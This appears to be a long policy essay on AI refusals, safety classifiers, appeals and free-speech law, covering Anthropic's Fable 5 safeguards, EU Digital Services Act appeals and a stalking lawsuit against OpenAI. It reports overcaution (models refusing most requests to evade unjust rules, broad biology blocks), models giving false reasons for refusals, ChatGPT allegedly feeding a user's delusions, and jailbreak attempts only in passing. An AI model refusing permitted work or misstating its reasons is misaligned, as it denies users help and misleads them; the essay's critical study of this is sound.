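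SpeechMap's proposed public record of government demands would help more than a new right to sue. FIRE supports the SMART Act, a bill that would require federal officials to disclose their communications with online services, including chatbots, about moderating content. Such records would provide the evidence that the *Murthy* plaintiffs lacked. The law's value would depend on its exemptions, since a version that exempted national security would not have covered any of the Fable 5 negotiations.

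### When no official asked for anything

Foreign governments may affect refusals without contacting a developer. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, tested for this in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published in July 2026. It asked ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. It compared places that restrict political speech with places that permit it, using ratings from the advocacy group Freedom House. The Board used Google's and Microsoft's ordinary commercial services, which ran the models mostly on American computers. It sent its requests from Australia, so no repressive government's law applied to the person asking.

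On average the models refused 14% of requests about permissive places and 34% of requests about restrictive ones. Some of the reasons they gave were false. Models sometimes refused to criticise leaders such as Xi Jinping or the Saudi crown prince, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, and then wrote the same flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles III. Google's Gemini 3 Pro responded that it could not produce material that violated Thailand's law against insulting the king.

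The models were no less willing to give opinions about restrictive governments than about permissive ones. When they gave an opinion, they were more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries, often citing the danger to the protester.

That advice suggests an innocent explanation for part of the gap. A flyer attacking the Thai king can put its author in prison, so a model trained to avoid harm may have learned to avoid writing one. Training data from heavily censored countries could have a similar effect, and so could a deliberate restriction. The Board says it cannot determine the cause. It used few prompts and warns against drawing conclusions about any particular model.

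The person who wanted the flyer is in the same position whatever caused the refusal. The *Freedman* safeguards offer little help if the model absorbed the habit in training, because they were designed for a censor whom a court can order to justify a ban, and in that case there is none. The Board recommends that companies tell users when a law, a company policy, or formal or informal government pressure has influenced a refusal, and which country is involved. A company can do that for restrictions it knows about. To find the others, it would have to run comparisons like the Board's on its own models. It would then have to decide whether to remove the difference through further training.

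## The case for blocking first when misuse could be catastrophic

Some gene therapies use the shell of a simple virus to carry a new gene into a patient's cells. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it described a test in which its models predicted how a genetic change would affect the way such a shell assembles. Anthropic had not trained the models for this task, but they outperformed specialised protein models. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. A researcher and an attacker might send identical requests, and the model would give them the same answer.

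### Why developers block requests that are probably harmless

Anthropic's main concern is uplift, its term for help with causing serious harm that a malicious person could not have got elsewhere, such as from a search engine. Its earlier models blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It widened the block for Fable 5 because it was worried about well-resourced attackers and models had become better at practical scientific work. In the technical document released with Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards can "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for help with novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for previous models.

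In its August post on biology, Anthropic argued that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research, and cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably run offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Ordinary research can also look alarming, as when scientists developing captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

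A wrongful refusal is also easier for a developer to correct than a harmful answer. Anthropic can answer a wrongly blocked researcher's question the next day, but it can't take back instructions that someone has already copied. The judge who stopped *The Progressive* from publishing its hydrogen bomb article similarly weighed the harm of wrongly silencing a magazine against the risk of nuclear war.

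This is why developers use a safety margin. According to Anthropic, a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier launch.

The margin also protects against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. If the classifier blocked only dangerous requests, any successful jailbreak would produce a dangerous answer. Most jailbreaks are narrow, and with a wide margin, someone who gets slightly past the boundary usually reaches only harmless material. Anthropic puts every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June in this minor category, including the one that led to the model's suspension.

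A safety margin is hard to reconcile with *Freedman*'s burden of proof, under which the censor loses the doubtful cases.

### One correct block in a thousand

Suppose a model receives one million requests, of which 10 are harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These numbers are invented, but a classifier this accurate would be good.

The classifier blocks an average of 9.9 of the 10 harmful requests and 1% of the 999,990 harmless ones, which is about 10,000. Only about 1 in 1,000 blocks is therefore correct, even though the classifier classifies 99% of all requests correctly. Harmful requests are so rare that even a small error rate on harmless ones accounts for nearly all the blocks.

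If a developer had to show that each blocked request was more likely than not to be harmful, the usual standard in an American civil case, it would lose nearly every time. To meet that standard on average, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 100,000, a thousand times fewer than in the example. Closer review could not fix this, because the text of a request often does not contain the information needed to distinguish the researcher from the attacker.

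A more-likely-than-not standard would therefore rule out this kind of classifier. Some critics of AI refusals might welcome that, but it would also let through the 9.9 harmful requests. Whether this is a good trade depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which the standard doesn't account for.

### A threshold that counts the cost of each mistake

Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *C* the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless request, and *H* the cost of wrongly answering a harmful one. If the developer blocks the request, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If it answers, the expected cost is *p* × *H*. Blocking is better when

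*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half, the more-likely-than-not standard. Criminal law treats wrongful conviction as the worse mistake. Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the same formula requires about 91% certainty before convicting. Developers who fear a catastrophe reason the same way but reach the opposite result, because they think wrongly letting someone through is the worse mistake.

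In the example, the average flagged request has about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. In the table, a wrong block counts as a loss of one unit.

| Cost of one wrong answer (*H*/*C*) | Block if the chance of harm is above | Total cost of the wrong blocks | Harm the correct blocks prevent | Is blocking worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 1% | 10,000 | 990 | No |
| 1,000 | About 0.1% | 10,000 | 9,900 | Almost exactly even |
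| 10,000 | About 0.01% | 10,000 | 99,000 | Yes |

If answering a dangerous request is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the developer should block even when 999 of every 1,000 blocked requests are harmless. If it is only 100 times as bad, blocking those same requests with the same classifier does about ten times as much harm as good.

A ratio of 10,000 isn't extreme for biological weapons. If a wrong block delays a researcher by an hour, the corresponding harm is 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's working time. A single death is a far greater harm. For a request that might help someone write a crude phishing email, a ratio of 100 could easily be too high.

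The calculation also gives a version of the *Freedman* burden that could work for AI. The developer would still have to justify the block, but by proving that the risk exceeds the threshold, not that harm is likely. It would need evidence for *H*, *C* and the classifier's error rates, and most of this evidence concerns the rule as a whole, not one user's request.

### Where the numbers could mislead

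The formula is only useful if someone checks the inputs, because a developer that can name any value for *H* can justify blocking anything. If the possible harm is the end of civilisation, even a one-in-a-billion chance will pass the test, and the developer would have to block everything, including a question about lab results.

*H* should count only the harm that the answer itself would add. A pandemic might kill millions, but one answer about growing cells does not cause one, and an attacker needs many other things to go right. If a weaker model or a textbook gives the same help, *H* is close to zero, however frightening the subject. Anthropic made essentially this argument against the June suspension. It also limits what Anthropic can claim for its own classifiers, so a developer defending a block should have to show test results comparing its model with what people can already use.

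*C* varies even more. Where a good fallback means a wrong block does almost no harm, the threshold falls and more blocking is reasonable. But an average value of *C* can obscure severe harm to a small group, including the biologists who might develop treatments for the diseases the classifier is meant to guard against.

The 99% catch rate is also optimistic against a skilled attacker, who can rephrase a request and try again. Some evidence suggests that the cybersecurity classifiers are hard to evade. According to Anthropic, a bounty programme ran for more than 1,000 hours without anyone finding a jailbreak that would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. One outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with no harmful single requests, even with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. If attackers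 get through half the time, only about one block in 2,000 is correct, and the case for blocking is half as strong.

Finally, the average chance of harm among blocked requests is a poor guide to the risk from those that only just met the threshold for blocking. The 10,000 flagged requests might include a few dozen that look alarming and thousands that barely look suspicious. Blocking those thousands could do more harm than good even if the classifier is beneficial overall.

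### What Fable 5's caution cost

Anthropic admitted at launch that Fable 5's safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal", and said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure counts every fallback, including correct ones, so it is an upper limit on the disruption, not a false positive rate. But if harmful requests are as rare as in the example, the fallback rate and the false positive rate are nearly the same. If ten sessions in a million were harmful and 5% of all sessions triggered a fallback, about one fallback in 5,000 would be correct.

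A figure for all sessions is also a poor measure of the effect on people in the affected fields. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had sent routine work to Opus 4.8 in early tests, including incident response and basic forensics, which defenders do after an attack. These were one person's initial tests, but they suggest the classifier was reacting more to the subject of security than to signs of an attack.

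Goldman reported that Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, in the newsletter Interconnects, also described the biology and cybersecurity filters as quite sensitive, but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use them and was consistent in doing so. Its serious criticism was of the hidden limits on AI research. Users seem to object less to broad blocks than to hidden ones.

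In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules, which it calls a constitution. Staff added detailed descriptions of harmless uses so that the classifier would allow them, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then retrained the classifier and checked that it still "generally" caught harmful requests and research that could be used for good or harm. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Molecular design stayed blocked, and Constantin (2026) noted in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that virology and toxicology did too.

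With the next model, Anthropic began allowing users to ask for help finding software vulnerabilities, though not for code that exploits them. *Made with Fable 5.1* announced 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because of this change. Some of the improvement therefore came from loosening the rule, not from a more accurate classifier. Elsewhere, the same announcement gives the figure as about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which includes correct blocks as well.

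Anthropic has also used "false positive" in different senses. In the August post, the term covers very low-risk requests inside the safety margin. The technical document for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses the classifier "is not intended to block", which would exclude requests in the margin. Under that definition, a classifier could block thousands of harmless requests and have no false positives. Any outside review would first have to settle on a definition.

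According to the same document, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because the model is better at hacking. Its classifiers still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, though they trigger more readily than Opus 5's. As models improve, *H* rises and the threshold for blocking falls. Better classifiers can offset this, but the margin won't necessarily shrink steadily. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable 5.2, released in November, still has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and directs organisations in those fields to apply for Mythos.

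### Two ways to read an 85% cut

For Anthropic, the August cut shows that blocking first worked. It released a powerful model in June to everyone who didn't need it for biology, and improved the classifier while they used it. Anthropic made the cut within two months, without an order from any official or court, which is faster than the Supreme Court's 74-day limit for seized photographs. It also spent weeks describing exceptions, which it would have had little reason to do if it simply liked blocking things.

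A critic can use the same figure to argue that if Anthropic could remove 85% of biology fallbacks without a serious loss of safety, most of the original ones were unnecessary. The broad classifier was in use for about forty days, excluding the suspension. During that time, affected users could not make Anthropic justify it, it had no expiry date, and Anthropic chose when to fix it.

Both readings are partly right. The arithmetic supports a wide margin while a developer knows little about how well its classifier works, but not once the developer could do better. If the 85% cut applied to the earlier example, wrong blocks would fall from about 10,000 to 1,500, and about one block in 150 would be correct. Blocking would then be worthwhile whenever a wrong answer was more than about 150 times as bad as a wrong block, instead of 1,000 times, so the developer could defend its blocks with a much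 weaker claim about catastrophe.

Anthropic says it checked how many harmful requests the new classifier lets through, but it gave no rate in the August post. If the catch rate fell from 99% to 98%, the cut was clearly right at almost any value of *H*. If it fell to 50%, the cut was a mistake at the highest values of *H*. About five more harmful answers would get through, and they would outweigh the 8,500 people spared a wrong block if each did more harm than about 1,700 wrong blocks. Publishing a precise catch rate might help attackers a little, but Anthropic could show it to a reviewer in confidence.

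*Freedman* suggests a fairly modest remedy, a fixed end date for the launch margin. The developer could block broadly at launch, but after perhaps sixty days it would have to narrow the block or publish its reasons for keeping it. Anthropic would have met that deadline in biology with a day to spare.

### Refusals that no catastrophe explains

The argument for blocking first applies to a few subjects where an answer could contribute to mass harm, but models refuse many other requests. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models would help people get round rules that do not deserve obedience, such as a housing policy that discriminates against families or a workplace rule that an employer changed retroactively.

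The researchers used an AI model to write 1,290 requests and filtered out cases in which a reasonable person might defend the rule. A control group of requests concerned fair rules. They sent the requests, with no extra instructions, to 18 configurations of models from seven families, including Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4. Another AI model sorted the answers without being shown which model had written them. Its judgments on whether an answer helped closely matched those of two human reviewers.

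The models failed to help with 75.4% of requests to evade an unjust or absurd rule. This figure includes outright refusals and answers that offered sympathy or suggested a lawyer but did not do what the user asked. More than half of the requests needed information that might be dangerous in itself, such as how to get past a security system, but the models also failed to help with 59.6% of the remaining requests.

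The models often understood the user's point. In more than half of the refusals, the model discussed whether the rule was legitimate and then declined anyway, so failure to notice the injustice was not the main problem.

Models that refused less often did not always show better judgment. Grok 4 helped with 58% of requests about bad rules, but also with a third of those about fair ones. The GPT-5.4 models helped with at most 11% of requests about bad rules. Pattison and colleagues judged the Claude and Gemini models best at telling bad rules from fair ones, though none did so reliably.

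The one excuse for the models' refusals is that they had only the user's account, and a real landlord might describe the housing policy very differently. In *Carroll v. Princess Anne*, the Supreme Court faulted a judge for hearing only one side. But that can't justify refusing by default when the stakes are low. If wrongly answering a question about a housing association's rules is about as bad as wrongly refusing, a model should answer when the request is more than 50% likely to be justified.

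Other research suggests that models that are more cautious about dangerous subjects also tend to be more cautious about harmless ones. Cui and colleagues (2025), whose work Pattison and colleagues summarise, tested 32 models on prompts that sound toxic but are safe, and found a correlation of 0.89 between how safe a model was and how often it refused harmless requests. This suggests that many developers made their models safer partly by making them refuse more of everything. The correlation does not prove that any one developer must accept this trade-off, and Anthropic's August rewrite is evidence that careful work can improve it.

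A developer should not be able to defend every refusal by pointing to biological weapons. The risk of catastrophe justifies a classifier that targets virology much better than it justifies a model's trained tendency to refuse to help a tenant. For refusals like the tenant's, something close to the ordinary burden of proof would be reasonable.

### A successful appeal that may have been a mistake

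The best-documented case of a wrong release began with an account ban. In April 2026, an anonymous woman, suing as Doe, filed a lawsuit against OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to stalk and harass her. Most of what follows comes from Doe's *Complaint* (2026), whose allegations no court had tested. She had not seen his chat logs when she filed it, so she relied on documents he had sent her and on his emails with OpenAI, which he had copied to her.

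According to the complaint, the man had come to believe he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. ChatGPT allegedly encouraged these beliefs and told him he was a "level 10 in sanity". It also wrote dozens of psychological reports about the woman, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues.

Around 28 August 2025, OpenAI told him it was deactivating his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. He appealed at once. OpenAI rejected the appeal later that day, saying it had carefully reviewed the account and would not consider further appeals. The next day it apologised, saying it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account. The complaint attributes the reversal to a human member of the safety team.

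In November the woman reported him to OpenAI, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling." She says the company never followed up. Police arrested him in January 2026 on four felony counts, including communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility, but in April it ordered his release because the state had delayed the transfer.

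If the allegations are true, OpenAI should not have restored the account. It is less clear whether the original ban was correct on its stated ground. The complaint says the user had a conversation titled "Fetal suffocation calculation", which sounds like planning for violence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* suggests, as a guess, that it probably concerned his theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women deprives fetuses of oxygen. The titles of his files, reproduced in the complaint, support that guess. A reviewer looking for mass-casualty weapons may have found strange medical theories, correctly concluded that the classifier had misfired, and missed that the user was dangerous to one particular person.

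That possibility matters for designing appeals, because a reviewer who checks only whether a block fits its category may restore access to someone who is dangerous for another reason. OpenAI's emails, as quoted, gave no reasons for the rejection or the reversal, so outsiders cannot tell which mistake it made. Written reasons would have helped here, though they are usually proposed to benefit the person banned.

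The case also shows a gap in the courtroom model. When Maryland's board defended a ban, it represented the public that the film would supposedly harm. In an appeal to OpenAI, no one represented the woman, and OpenAI had its own interest in keeping a paying subscriber.

One lawsuit can't show how often appeals go wrong, because the appeal that put a dangerous person back online will end up in court, while the thousands that rightly restored an account will not. Most of the users whose bans Anthropic has reversed may be harmless.

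### When a court ordered the block

In her *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (Doe, 2026), the woman then asked a judge to temporarily bar OpenAI from giving the man access to any of its products, including ChatGPT. She also asked that OpenAI make sure he had not opened new accounts. OpenAI had already suspended him on 8 April, the day it said it was first told about the situation. The complaint alleges that she had told the company five months earlier.

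On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May. Kahn also told it to give the man's chat logs to the woman's lawyers by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

The order turned OpenAI's own ban into state action, which raised a First Amendment question that the woman's lawyers did not address in their application. OpenAI addressed it by citing *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law that barred registered sex offenders from social media. OpenAI argued that banning someone from ChatGPT for every purpose, including looking up information, was similarly too broad.

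The court apparently did not discuss the user's First Amendment rights, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), which relied on a research assistant who followed the hearing. The user was not a party to the case, and the court did not hear from him. According to the post, an emergency order might be justified, especially where another court has found that someone committed a crime and is seriously unwell, but it is doubtful that a court can restrict a person's speech in a separate case without hearing them.

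The order did fairly well against some of the *Freedman* requirements. The person who wanted the block had to ask a court for it, a judge decided within days, and the order was set to expire in about three weeks. Its main fault, as in *Carroll*, was that the man it affected was not there to argue against it, although OpenAI made part of his argument. Given the alleged threats, a short block followed by a hearing where he or a lawyer could speak would have been easy to defend. If OpenAI could enforce it, a narrower order might also have been possible, such as one that let him look things up but stopped ChatGPT from writing about the woman.

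The claim for damages could affect appeals more than the temporary order does. OpenAI also faces a suit over a murder-suicide that followed a man's long conversations with ChatGPT, as Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. If courts make developers pay damages for restoring a dangerous user's account, the fear of lawsuits that already encourages blocking will extend to appeals, and reviewers will have a strong reason to uphold bans even when they doubt them.

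## The case that individual appeals cannot repair automated blocking

In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the social media companies that had made them. The companies reversed 30%, or nearly 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Those reversals may support giving AI users the same right to appeal, but two writers on content moderation raise objections that would still apply. Emma Llansó objects to automatic screening itself, however accurate it becomes. The law professor Evelyn Douek thinks appeals draw attention away from the choices that cause the errors.

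### Asking a machine for permission

Upload filters check a post before anyone else can see it. Llansó (2020), in *No amount of “AI” in content moderation will solve filtering’s prior-restraint problem*, rejects the claim, often made by politicians and technology companies, that AI can fix these filters' failings. On this view, even a filter that never made a mistake would force everyone to get a machine's approval before speaking. Winning an appeal wouldn't change that, because the winner's next post has to go through the same filter. In *Freedman*, Justice Douglas similarly thought no procedure could make film censorship boards acceptable.

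The argument is harder to apply to AI models. A platform can skip screening by publishing posts unread and waiting for complaints, but a model has to process a request to answer it, and its training affects every answer. If a developer removed the safety classifier, the model would still refuse requests it was trained to refuse.

Llansó is still right that accuracy is not enough, since even a perfectly accurate version of Anthropic's biology classifier would block the vaccine researcher.

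### When prevention makes sense

Chiao and Harel (2023), in *Content Moderation Online*, take a less absolute position. They imagine a button that painlessly makes one person lose interest in assaulting another, and there seems little reason not to press it. But a button that stopped every assault, as Canadian law defines the word, would also stop comforting hugs and pats on the back, because the definition covers any intentional touching without consent. Police and prosecutors ignore such contact because they can look at what happened before deciding whether to punish anyone.

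Chiao and Harel favour preventing speech in advance when the rule closely fits the harm and missing a violation is worse than blocking something innocent. Their clearest example is child sexual abuse imagery. A filter will sometimes stop a grandparent from sharing a baby photo, and Facebook once censored the photograph of Kim Phuc fleeing a napalm attack in the Vietnam War. But prosecuting people afterwards doesn't undo the harm to an abused child. There are also too many posts to hold a hearing on each one, which favours filters.

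Chiao and Harel object to prevention partly because a trial is public, while a filter follows an internal company policy. People also revise their norms by breaking them and arguing about the result, as when Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat. A filter that prevented every violation would also prevent those arguments. They conclude that prevention best suits "tightly specified, high-stakes expressive acts, subject to stable and widely agreed upon norms".

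A ban on instructions for biological weapons meets most of this test because the stakes are enormous and hardly anybody expects the norm to change. The launch version of Fable 5's classifier failed on specification because "almost all biology" is not a narrowly defined category, though the August rewrite brought it closer to passing. A model's refusal to help a tenant get around a discriminatory housing policy fails nearly every part of the test. The danger is small, people ought to be arguing about the policy, and nobody outside the conversation sees the refusal.

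An AI developer's alternative to prevention is to answer the request and leave the police to deal with anyone who misuses the answer. That could work if someone uses the answer to write a phishing email, but not if they use it to start an epidemic.

### Filters that European courts allowed

The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive makes services such as YouTube liable for infringing uploads unless they make best efforts to keep them off. Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul parts of this rule, arguing that it amounted to censorship in advance. In *Poland v. Parliament* (case C-401/19), decided in April 2022, the court agreed with much of the complaint. It accepted that large services could comply only by checking uploads automatically before publication, and that this restricts free expression.

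The court upheld the rule anyway, because of its safeguards. A filter must adequately tell lawful uploads from unlawful ones. Services don't have to block material if they would need to make their own legal assessment to know it was unlawful. Users can complain about the remaining mistakes, and a human has to review the decision. The court treated complaints as an addition to an accurate filter, so a company could not defend a bad filter by pointing to its appeals process.

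Vargas Penagos (2025), in *The digital prior restraint*, sets this ruling beside those of the European Court of Human Rights, a separate court whose case law the EU's judges follow on free expression. The human rights court does not prohibit prior restraints but subjects them to "the most careful scrutiny". In *Cumhuriyet Vakfi v. Turkey* (2013), which concerned a temporary injunction against a newspaper, it called for "close examination of the procedural safeguards embedded in the system". But in *Sanchez v. France* (2023), it thought some automatic filtering or later moderation desirable to remove clearly unlawful comments quickly.

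Most research on upload filters has focused on filters that a law or court requires. Vargas Penagos also examines filters that platforms adopt voluntarily, partly because the Digital Services Act obliges platforms to restrict speech in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner".

If a European law required AI developers to use a wide safety margin, *Poland v. Parliament* would be an obstacle, because such a margin deliberately blocks harmless requests. A court might well allow more error than that ruling did for copyright, where a missed violation causes financial loss rather than death. It would still have to decide how much more error to allow, and the availability of individual appeals would not determine that limit.

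### Errors that start with the design

Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, argues against comparing content moderation to a court. Regulators tend to treat moderation as a series of small trials, so they offer users court-like protections such as reasons, a hearing and an appeal. Douek calls the result "accountability theatre" because companies make their most important choices when they design the system, before anyone has posted anything.

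Douek gave an example in an interview with Hendrix (2022) on the podcast *The Sunday Show*. Early in the pandemic, Facebook banned advertisements for masks, and its enforcement also caught volunteers who were making masks. An appeal might have restored one volunteer's post, but the decision that mattered was how many volunteers Facebook would wrongly block to stop more sellers of counterfeits. Anthropic made the same kind of decision when it set the safety margin for Fable 5.

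Reviewers also can't always see the reason for a decision from a single case. Platforms sometimes remove accounts for acting together, although each post looks harmless, and a reviewer who sees only one post would restore it. The same could happen if someone spreads attempts to extract a model's reasoning over thousands of innocent-looking requests.

Douek doubts that appeals do much even for the people who use them. Restoring a post six months later achieves little when people are no longer discussing its subject, and human reviewers also make many mistakes. Douek thinks large companies like having content moderation compared to a court because the comparison keeps regulators away from the design of their products.

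Douek proposes that companies separate the staff who enforce the rules from those responsible for growth or for lobbying governments. Companies would also publish annual plans describing how they enforce their rules and what could go wrong, and auditors would check the plans. An AI developer's plan could state how wide each safety margin is and why. Douek accepts that an American government probably could not dictate the error rate, so the proposal relies mainly on disclosure.

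### What happened when Europe tried appeals

When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act entitles the user to a statement of reasons that includes how to challenge the decision. Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Article 21 adds independent bodies, certified by national regulators, that decide disputes outside court. The DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* explains that people can also use these bodies when a platform leaves up a post they reported. The bodies can't impose a binding decision on the platform, which only has to engage with them in good faith, but users can still sue.

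Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* totals the figures from the standard reports that very large platforms filed for the second half of 2025. The platforms disclosed outcomes for 45.3 million internal complaints and had fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of them. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints and did not disclose their outcomes.

The best figures on the next stage come from the *Transparency Report* (2026) of Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body that handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller services.

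| Who decided | Period | Decisions | Went against the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platforms themselves (Maynard) | July to December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39.1% |
| All outside bodies (Maynard) | July to December 2025 | 7,770 | 85.5% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, every decision | April 2025 to March 2026 | About 10,300 | 88% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, where it saw the disputed material | April 2025 to March 2026 | About 2,900 | 59% |

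Default decisions seem to explain much of the 85.5% that Maynard reads as users' success rate before an independent judge. The Appeals Centre can decide for the user if a platform doesn't send the disputed material within 30 days, and by its own figures it did so in 72% of its decisions. When it could examine the material, it ruled against the platform 59% of the time. The 59% isn't the platforms' overall error rate, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case.

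The default rule resembles the first *Freedman* safeguard, except that a film board that did not go to court had to issue the licence, while a platform that loses by default can leave the account suspended. This difference matters most for suspensions, the largest group of eligible disputes. Meta supplied material in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over Facebook and Instagram accounts. The Centre says it hears every week from frustrated users who won their disputes but saw no change.

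The Centre took 65 days on average, slightly less than the 74 days the US Supreme Court allowed for seized photographs. The 65 days do not include time a user may already have spent complaining to the platform.

These figures weaken Douek's claim about theatre. Platforms reversed 17.7 million decisions in six months, and presumably most of the people involved were glad. Douek's point about design holds up better. If platforms learned from appeals, the share of decisions they reverse should fall, but the latest share is higher than the Commission's 30% for the first two years. The two totals may count complaints differently, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

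The Centre also judges a platform mainly against the platform's own policies, so a user who thinks the policy is wrong will usually lose, as the vaccine researcher would. The European Commission reports that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced a company's own terms rather than a law.

### Who appeals and who gives up

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions, once reported that for every person who asked it to remove someone else's post, 20 asked it to restore their own. Douek told Hendrix that Facebook was surely not 20 times worse at removing posts than at leaving them up. People care more about their own posts than about other people's, so most appeals come from users whose posts were removed.

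The imbalance was much smaller at the Appeals Centre, where 39% of eligible disputes were requests to remove someone else's content. Organisations account for much of the difference. The Centre reviewed more than 1,000 disputes from three groups that campaign against hate speech, and another group filed hundreds about racist abuse after a single football match. These groups appealed on behalf of people who probably would not have appealed themselves.

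Most users who lose an internal complaint go no further. Maynard counted 14,989 disputes filed with outside bodies, or about one for every 1,800 lost internal complaints. Many users have probably never heard of the outside bodies, though they may also have accepted the platform's answer. The Appeals Centre complains that platforms still don't clearly tell users about these bodies, despite a legal duty to do so.

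Some platforms also punish people for complaining too much. The Act allows suspensions when complaints are manifestly unfounded, and platforms imposed 1.65 million of them in the second half of 2025. YouTube imposed more than 90% of these. It also reversed its decision in only 9.6% of complaints, while TikTok did so in 46.2% and the clothing retailer SHEIN in 93.5%. A low rate could mean that a company makes good decisions, receives many unfounded complaints or seldom admits mistakes.

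People who report illegal posts seem to do worse on appeal than people whose posts are removed. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026), a question from a member of the European Parliament, cites research by HateAid, a German organisation that supports targets of online abuse. HateAid's complaints through platforms' internal systems succeeded 24% of the time in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025.

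AI appeals would probably be even more one-sided. A customer with a suspended account has a strong reason to appeal, but someone with one blocked prompt will usually rephrase it or give up. People endangered by an answer that a model should have refused rarely learn that the answer exists. Campaign groups can't search for such answers the way they search for hateful posts, because the conversations are private.

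### Does the Act cover a chatbot's refusal?

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it responds to users' queries, including by searching the web, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026).

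The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). According to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks of its search function, submit to independent audits, give access to data and publish reports. They do not list a right of appeal for users. The Act's appeal provisions, Articles 20 and 21, apply to online platforms (services that store users' content and spread it to the public), not to search engines.

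Article 17 covers more services, including any that host users' content, but it concerns action against something the user supplied. When a model refuses a request, the user has supplied only a prompt, and the withheld answer did not exist yet and would not have been written by the user. A refusal to generate text therefore does not seem to be a restriction under the Act.

A lawyer could argue otherwise, because Article 17 also covers suspending part of a service when a user's content breaks the company's terms, and a prompt is content. That argument seems weak when the model declines one request but keeps answering others. It is much stronger for a suspended account, which Article 17 expressly mentions, provided that storing users' conversations makes ChatGPT a hosting service.

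ChatGPT is therefore about to get roughly the kind of regulation Douek prefers, with oversight of the system and no individual appeal against a refusal. The Act's risk assessments must consider fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and information, so the Commission could ask how often ChatGPT wrongly refuses a search. Its power to ask about a refusal to write a political flyer, which involves no search, is less clear. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many questions to stay open until the Commission has supervised ChatGPT for some months.

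### Appeals as evidence

Kate Klonick, whose work Douek had criticised, thinks the choice between appeals and systemic oversight is a false one. In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023), she denies that scholars ever held the simple courtroom picture and argues that individual decisions are part of any system worth studying. She also worries that dismissing appeals could undo protections that advocates spent years winning, and is wary of Douek's alternative, a new government agency to oversee the least visible parts of moderation.

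European experience gives Klonick some support. A Slovak group called digiQ took disputes about hate speech to the Appeals Centre, mostly over posts in Slovak that automated filters had missed or platforms had never assessed. The Centre ruled against the platforms in 84% of the disputes it could review. A rate that high in one language suggests that the filters work poorly in Slovak, which a single missed post would not show. The Centre submitted these cases as evidence for an official report on systemic risks, at the invitation of the Commission and national regulators.

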